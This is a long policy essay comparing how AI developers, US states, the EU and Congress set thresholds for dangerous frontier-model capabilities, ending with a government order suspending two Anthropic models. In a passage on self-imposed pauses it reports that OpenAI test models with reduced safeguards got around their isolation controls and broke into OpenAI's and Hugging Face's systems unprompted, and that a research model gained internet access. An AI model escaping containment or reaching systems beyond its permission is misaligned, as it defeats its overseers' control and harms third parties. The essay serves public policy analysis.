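The higher threshold is for new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, at every step from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic specifies in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, that the specialists number in the hundreds, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The comparison is with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

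At this higher level, Anthropic plans to do less than it recommends. It recommends that developers make their models hard to misuse or steal, even for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. But Anthropic commits only to protections as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and to advising policymakers on how to detect and respond to such attacks.

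Anthropic also judges its own models and acts on the result. Its experts write a risk report, and its chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy make the "ultimate determination" about whether to go ahead. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the decision rests largely on the argument that rival models pose the same risks. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information.

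Anthropic's lower threshold, like OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help for novices, has no number, so whoever judges the model also decides how much help is significant. Anthropic can also change the thresholds. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and in May it rewrote the higher biological threshold to match the danger better. That change required approval from Anthropic's board but not from any government.

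### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic kept every protection already in force but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

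Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for this, one of which was that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

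Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the measures might be impossible for one company, since RAND itself describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". There was also a collective action problem, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

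Williams and Freund also discuss the conflict of interest that arises when a developer judges its own models. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now says that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. National regulators could do this eventually, and auditors or standards organisations could do it sooner on a voluntary basis.

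Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report justifying a release despite finding the risk too high would not have the same effect. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as requiring board approval for any model above a certain level. And if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic have been pushing harder for regulation.

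However, a footnote in the second version weakened the old promise by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from looser measures and promises to tighten them in certain cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. If all its competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

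Williams and Freund concluded that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain a promise it would not honour. That seems right, but a company can be honest about a decision and still be to blame for it. Anthropic could still hold back a model it considered too dangerous, whatever its rivals did. In its favour, it has promised to publish the evidence outsiders would need to judge its excuse. If it goes ahead partly because rival models pose similar risks, its risk report has to compare those models with its own and describe its efforts to bring about regulation.

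### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

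OpenAI uses a much lower figure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. That framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If somebody used a model to make a virus that killed 500 people, the deaths alone would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's own. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ and still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A company is free to keep its own definition as long as it obeys the law, but when OpenAI asks legislators to deal with "severe" risks, they should ask which definition it means.

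Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model added one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, the additional expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. Two analysts could agree on that estimate and still disagree about whether it was severe, because the threshold includes no number. Their judgment would affect which requirements apply, since Google DeepMind has a separate, lower threshold, with lighter requirements, for harm that is "significant but not severe".

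The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. The table compares the companies' thresholds for models that could help people with modest skills or resources.

| | Who receives the help | What they could do with it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | No stated baseline |
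| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

Someone still has to decide when the safeguards on such a model are good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, the critic complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, similarly objects that the company relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

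That judgment can also depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind may treat the added risk of a release as low if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave every model poorly protected, since attackers can switch to a rival's model. A threshold that applies to every company would solve this collective action problem, so the companies have a good reason to want a government to set one.

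### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments have already asked the companies to set these thresholds themselves. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They were supposed to take advice from their home governments where appropriate, but the companies would make the final choice of threshold.

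*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six that signed in Seoul are not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. This version of the list predates Anthropic's February 2026 change.

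The published frameworks may not define intolerable risk. METR describes their thresholds as marking the capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The thresholds are useful for establishing when a company will add safeguards, but they do not define how much risk would be unacceptable once those safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind, for example, will release a model that has crossed a threshold if it judges the remaining risk to be at "an acceptable level".

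Anthropic's 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy. It sets thresholds and recommends what developers should do at each, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, so no one could enforce them.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the US government take over part of this work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately "determine the rules". It added that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab.

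Under the blueprint, developers would test their models for severe risks, publish the results and hire an outside auditor every year. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would also need its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide, and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

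The government would therefore set the rules for testing and disclosure, while each developer would still decide how much risk to accept in its own releases. Facebook asked for similar procedural regulation in 2020, but OpenAI's proposal goes further because a public body would test the product before anyone could buy it. A company that ignored a published warning would have to explain itself to customers and perhaps to a court. The proposal would give the government much less power than the revocable licence of 2023, but more than the voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed in 2025.

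The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which annotates the blueprint provision by provision. Khan points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on the term. OpenAI could reply that it wants Congress to build on state laws such as California's, which already has a definition. That would settle what counts as a catastrophe, but not how capable a model has to be, or how likely a catastrophe has to be, before the risk is too high.

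Khan's more serious worry is about measurement. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI) or loss of control, so the blueprint has CAISI develop methods with the developers, using measurements they supply. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", she writes. Tarn, the invented developer, captured its regulator this way when it chose the simulated water plants. The blueprint has not led to any such capture, since Congress has not adopted it. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over what they contain.

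The deadline is another weakness. Suppose the law allows 60 days for an evaluation, each one takes that long, and CAISI can run four at a time. If six developers submit models on the same day, two can go on sale without a finished evaluation. Khan objects that developers would be freest when the evaluator was most overloaded. But without a deadline, an official who disliked a company could block its model by never finishing the evaluation, which is a reasonable fear after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would deal with both problems.

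She also doubts that the blueprint protects small companies as well as OpenAI says. The audits and evaluations would be a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier, and how much that matters depends on where the threshold falls and who pays. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could assess the models without the new industry of certified private assessors that OpenAI wants CAISI to help create.

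In the blueprint, OpenAI openly keeps the release decision for developers, writes that they should remain responsible for it, and opposes blanket protection from liability, so it is not passing that responsibility to government. But this arrangement does not match the language of democratic choice around it. If a developer released a model against CAISI's advice and the model helped somebody start an epidemic, no elected government would have decided to take that risk. As Khan notes, compensation would not undo the harm.

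### Anthropic's framework and the power to block a model

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It recommends a definition of catastrophic harm in line with California's.

The framework would also limit the law to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Small companies would be exempt, as in Altman's 2023 proposal, but the cutoff depends on company size as well as danger. A company that used twice that much computation but earned $100 million and spent $300 million would be exempt even if its model could design a new virus. Anthropic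 suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start engaging a qualified independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and publish a review. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

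*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's introduction to its proposals, describes "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". The framework itself is more tentative and sets out possible approaches that legislators could combine. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The possible violations include failing to publish a report, using an unsuitable evaluator, giving the evaluator too little time or access, and releasing a model that the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation finds to pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

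One optional safeguard, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would greatly weaken the agency by letting it act only on those violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose the agency's scientists concluded that a model could help terrorists make a virus, but the developer and its evaluator both judged the risk low. The agency could not stop the release unless it could fault the evaluator's independence, qualifications, time or access, so an unelected evaluator would effectively decide whether the government could act.

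Anthropic's wish to limit an agency's discretion is understandable, because a government department had recently used its powers against the company during a dispute. But another of Anthropic's options would give much the same protection with fewer drawbacks. The agency could assess the danger itself but would have to persuade a court before imposing a remedy, with a fast procedure for emergencies. A judge could then stop officials from punishing a company they disliked, and the officials could still take account of their own scientists' findings. Anthropic also says that a government agency could eventually do the evaluator's work itself, which would return the judgment to a public body.

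The table shows who would make each decision. It includes Altman's 2023 proposal for comparison.

| | Names the category | Sets the limit on risk | Judges the model | Decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, 2023 | Congress | Congress or the new agency | Agency, with independent experts | Agency |
| OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 | Congress | Developer, after CAISI's advice | Developer and CAISI | Developer |
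| Anthropic's framework with court enforcement | Congress | Agency and court | Developer, evaluator and agency | Developer, unless a court stops it |
| Anthropic's framework with cabined discretion | Congress | Mostly the evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Developer, unless the agency finds a listed violation |

Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require. Its policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. A law copied from the framework would therefore require more work from its rivals than from Anthropic. By Carpenter's standard, that difference alone would not prove regulatory capture.

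Parts of the proposal would constrain Anthropic too. Its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, while the proposed law would require it regularly. No agency can currently block a Claude model on the grounds the framework lists, so Anthropic's support for such a power is a sign of good faith. But Anthropic could commission regular outside reviews without waiting for Congress. It says that there are no well-established organisations for the work and that it has been running pilots. The lack of organisations will become a weaker excuse as suitable evaluators appear.

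Two other proposals would move some of the work outside national governments. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body, and Altman has proposed an international forum. A standards body can usually revise a technical test faster than a legislature can. But if the companies it tests can cut its budget, it has a reason to avoid any threshold that would keep their models off the market. A compulsory fee would help protect that budget, as an irrevocable trust did for Facebook's Oversight Board. An international forum could represent people who are at risk from American models but cannot vote in American elections, though national governments would probably still have to enforce its decisions.

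### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

Legislators had not yet acted on these proposals, so OpenAI had to apply its own limits. In the summer of 2026, it tested the hacking abilities of models whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

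*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training on 18 August and moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed another reason for caution, early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computation OpenAI needed.

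Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself had chosen the category and the threshold, judged that its model had crossed it, and decided which safeguards would allow work to continue. Still, it announced the result when doing so was inconvenient, which is some evidence against the worry that companies will never admit to crossing their own thresholds.

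OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company has adopted since. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" was for these documents to be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as nuclear power use. A safety case makes a company's reasoning easier to check, but somebody still has to decide how much risk it must rule out and whether it succeeds.

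Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The delay is consistent with Anthropic's policy, in which the company says it would strongly consider a pause even where it has not promised one.

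These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop for a few weeks without a law, so "we cannot act alone" is a poor excuse for refusing every limit. But one company's pause may achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate excludes any benefit to Anthropic from better security, but it supports the companies' claim that longer delays would need a common rule.

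According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to tell when a model has reached a threshold. This is more than Altman could offer Senator Ossoff in 2023, but the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

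## How governments have answered

Most governments that have legislated on dangerous capabilities have not set the threshold either. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all tell developers to set it themselves. Some members of Congress have tried to write a limit into law, so far without success. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no rule defined which models were too dangerous to sell.

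### Laws that leave the threshold to the developer

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

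- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover lawful military uses. It also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

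California's legislators named the category of harm and said how large a disaster has to be to count, but not how likely. Suppose one model adds one in 100 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people, and another adds one in 100,000. The attack is large enough in both cases, but the act's only guidance on whether either risk is likely enough is the word "material".

The act requires a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework for its frontier models. The company sets its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the framework must describe how it defines them. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

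The act still imposes new duties on large developers. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. That turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

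The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, forbidding large developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court would ultimately have decided what it meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the act also lost its protections for whistleblowers and, after "fierce opposition", its requirement for outside evaluations.

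Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those in the other two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits start in 2028, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations (Latham & Watkins, 2026). An auditor could report that Tarn had broken its own limit of 5 water plants in 100, but could not make Tarn set the limit at 2.

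The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. The details of how to do this are mostly in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories must decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept, and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. But each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

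The table draws mainly on CSIS's comparison. Under all four, the developer decides which capabilities are too dangerous without stronger safeguards.

| | Models covered | Harms covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one |
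| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Much the same | Optional, as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Much the same | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Over 10²⁵ operations, or any model that the EU's AI Office designates | Also large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Required, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts |

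### Enforced self-regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite discussed a system much like this, which they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and a public agency approves them or sends them back if they are too lax. The company's compliance staff enforce the rules, the agency monitors the staff, and the state can punish violations.

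A company that writes its own rules can fit them to its products and revise them faster than a legislature could. Its staff know where to look for violations, and its managers cannot easily dismiss a rule as absurd if they wrote it.

The case is stronger than usual for AI, because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger well. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon get top marks on the tests, results come without margins of error, and a certificate can be out of date once the model changes. They recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on a single day. A legislature that wrote a test score into a statute today might well choose the wrong test.

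The American state laws do not require an agency to approve the company's rules, a step that Ayres and Braithwaite thought essential. Suppose Tarn has written its limit of 5 into its framework under a law like California's, and its new model breaks into 7 plants. Tarn can raise the limit to 8, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. It would have to publish a summary of its test results by the day of release, so the public would find out, but Tarn would have obeyed the law. A rival that wrote only "we will consider the risk to water plants" would be even less constrained, because such a vague promise is harder to break.

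Companies that have asked governments to define harms still have to define them themselves. OpenAI says elected governments should set the rules, but California requires OpenAI to publish thresholds and leaves OpenAI to choose them. Yet Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the three states' laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as steps towards having critical decisions made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs". He is right about disclosure, incident reports and audits, which legislators decided to require, but the labs still decide how much danger is acceptable. Lehane did not ask the states to change this, and he warned them against "policy creep" and against taking on highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

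A company is not to blame if it asks a legislature to set a threshold and the legislature declines. But the company is then responsible for the threshold it chooses. A developer that answers criticism of its threshold by saying it complies with SB 53 is shifting that responsibility to California, which never approved the threshold.

Regulatory capture is harder to assess. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". SB 53 describes published safety frameworks as an existing industry best practice. These facts could mean companies wrote their own law, or that legislators sensibly started with what already worked.

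The outside evaluations come closer to Carpenter's standard of proof. A report commissioned by Newsom recommended them in June 2025. California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 that July but removed it before passing the bill, and New York also dropped its version. The report describes the public interest, and in both states the text moved away from it while the industry objected. Illinois passed its audit requirement a year later and Lehane welcomed it, which suggests that the idea was workable. But evidence that the companies' objections changed the legislators' minds is missing, and a governor worried about driving away employers might have wanted the same cuts.

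### Limits based on computing power

Governments have been most willing to set numerical thresholds for the computation used to train a model. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed a computation threshold, which is much harder to do for a threshold based on capability.

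The compute threshold in the state laws determines only which developers have to follow the rules. A developer may train a model with 10²⁷ operations as long as it does the paperwork.

Computation is also a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse each year. If better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a third as much computation each year, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 9 × 10²⁵ in 2027, just below the American threshold. By 2029 it would take 10²⁵, and could fall below the European threshold too. The model would be just as dangerous, and more companies could afford to train it.

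This may have started to happen. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. No Anthropic model was among the three. Yet a month earlier, White House officials had been worried enough about Anthropic's Mythos to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch's figures are estimates, so it may have missed some models. But if outsiders have to estimate which models a law covers, they can hardly check whether developers are obeying it.

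The EU deals with part of the problem by letting its AI Office designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Under an early version of SB 53, California's attorney general would have proposed such additions for the legislature to approve, which CSIS calls a longer but more democratic procedure. The final act gives the state's Department of Technology a weaker role. Each year it must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but no one has to recommend how much danger those developers may accept.

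### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted legislators to set the limits themselves, and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

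Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. By Epoch's count, about eighteen models had passed that figure by May.

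The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Stan gives its two definitions: a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had referred to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A model that only matched competent professionals at law, medicine and programming might have been banned under the summary's wording but allowed under the bill's. With either wording, somebody has to choose the tasks and the people to compare the model with. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets the definition about destroying or disempowering humanity.

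To catch danger earlier, the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call between them describe five, and each leaves something to settle:

| Trait | What somebody would still have to decide |
|---|---|
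| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | How much acceleration is "great" |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Whether breaking into a poorly protected practice system counts |
| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | How much more help than a textbook gives |
| Deceiving humans | Whether bluffing in a card game counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Whether saving notes that change later answers counts |

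The bill therefore has less of a threshold than it appears to. It forbids any system that shows even one trait, so the permitted amount is effectively zero, and the dispute becomes what counts as showing the trait. The developers' frameworks, despite their faults, at least specify who receives the help with a weapon and what they could do with it.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. This is less of a problem for Sanders and Casar because they want to stop the most advanced work and may think that today's models have already gone too far. It is more worrying that the penalties, up to 20 years in prison, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer should be able to tell from a criminal law whether a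 project is legal, and the phrase "could lead to" gives very little guidance.

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Its drafters might have more to base a definition on. According to Reason, METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Legislators could forbid a developer from improving its models faster than some multiple of their earlier rate until it met set conditions. The multiple would be debatable and the measurement rough, but legislators would have chosen the multiple in public, and a later Congress could change it.

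### Congress and the White House

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The argument in Washington has been as much about whether Congress or the states should legislate as about what the law should say. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for light national rules that would override the states' own.

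Members of Congress have since worked on several proposals, including a draft called the Great American AI Act. Lehane welcomed a proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and suggested that federal legislation incorporate what the three states had done. If Congress copied the state laws and overrode them, developers would still choose their own thresholds, but under a national law, and no state could later choose stricter ones. Legislators who want to preempt state laws should therefore say who will set the threshold once the states no longer can.

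According to the Daily Herald, Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed the delay on many in Washington being "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Leading the Future's spending gives the charge some support. But Cappelletti notes that Trump's resistance to more oversight had put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk, so the best-known people in the industry were asking for more oversight than the president would accept.

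The administration considered some forms of oversight. After Mythos appeared, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying an order that would allow powerful models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was much weaker. CSIS describes it as a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. According to Nguyen and colleagues, in July the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry-funded regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis's proposal was based on the same regulator.

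### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 10 June 2026, Amodei called for a federal agency with the power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered his company, Anthropic, to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for everyone.

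The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Jassy may have been right to speak up, but a public rule would have protected the decision from the suspicion that it depended on who could influence the president.

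Anthropic complied and objected the same day. It said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It doubted that any developer could make safeguards that nobody could bypass. It argued that if a narrow failure justified a recall, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

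On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a Commerce letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the order's remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards first, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what the company had changed. Other developers therefore could not tell from the episode how to avoid a similar order.

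The government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and OpenAI at first released the model only to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the two episodes "improvised regulation". Lehane's response was milder than Anthropic's. He wrote that models were "understandably" being tested before the federal framework was complete, but that an undefined process would not produce a coherent system.

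The officials may have had good evidence that they could not publish. They could also act within days, which no legislature could have done. But in Anthropic's case they made all four decisions themselves and explained none of them in public. They also used export controls, which are meant to restrict foreigners' access, to address a supposed flaw in Fable's safeguards that an American could misuse too. The order also cut off allied governments, some of which, according to Just Security, were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

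### Whether Anthropic had to accept the order

Anthropic had asked for government to have the power to block models, and a company that defers to government has to accept answers it dislikes. Some people thought Anthropic had no right to complain. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed what he called Amodei's fear mongering and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", as quoted by Just Security. Adam Thierer of R Street agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but criticised the order for politicising AI.

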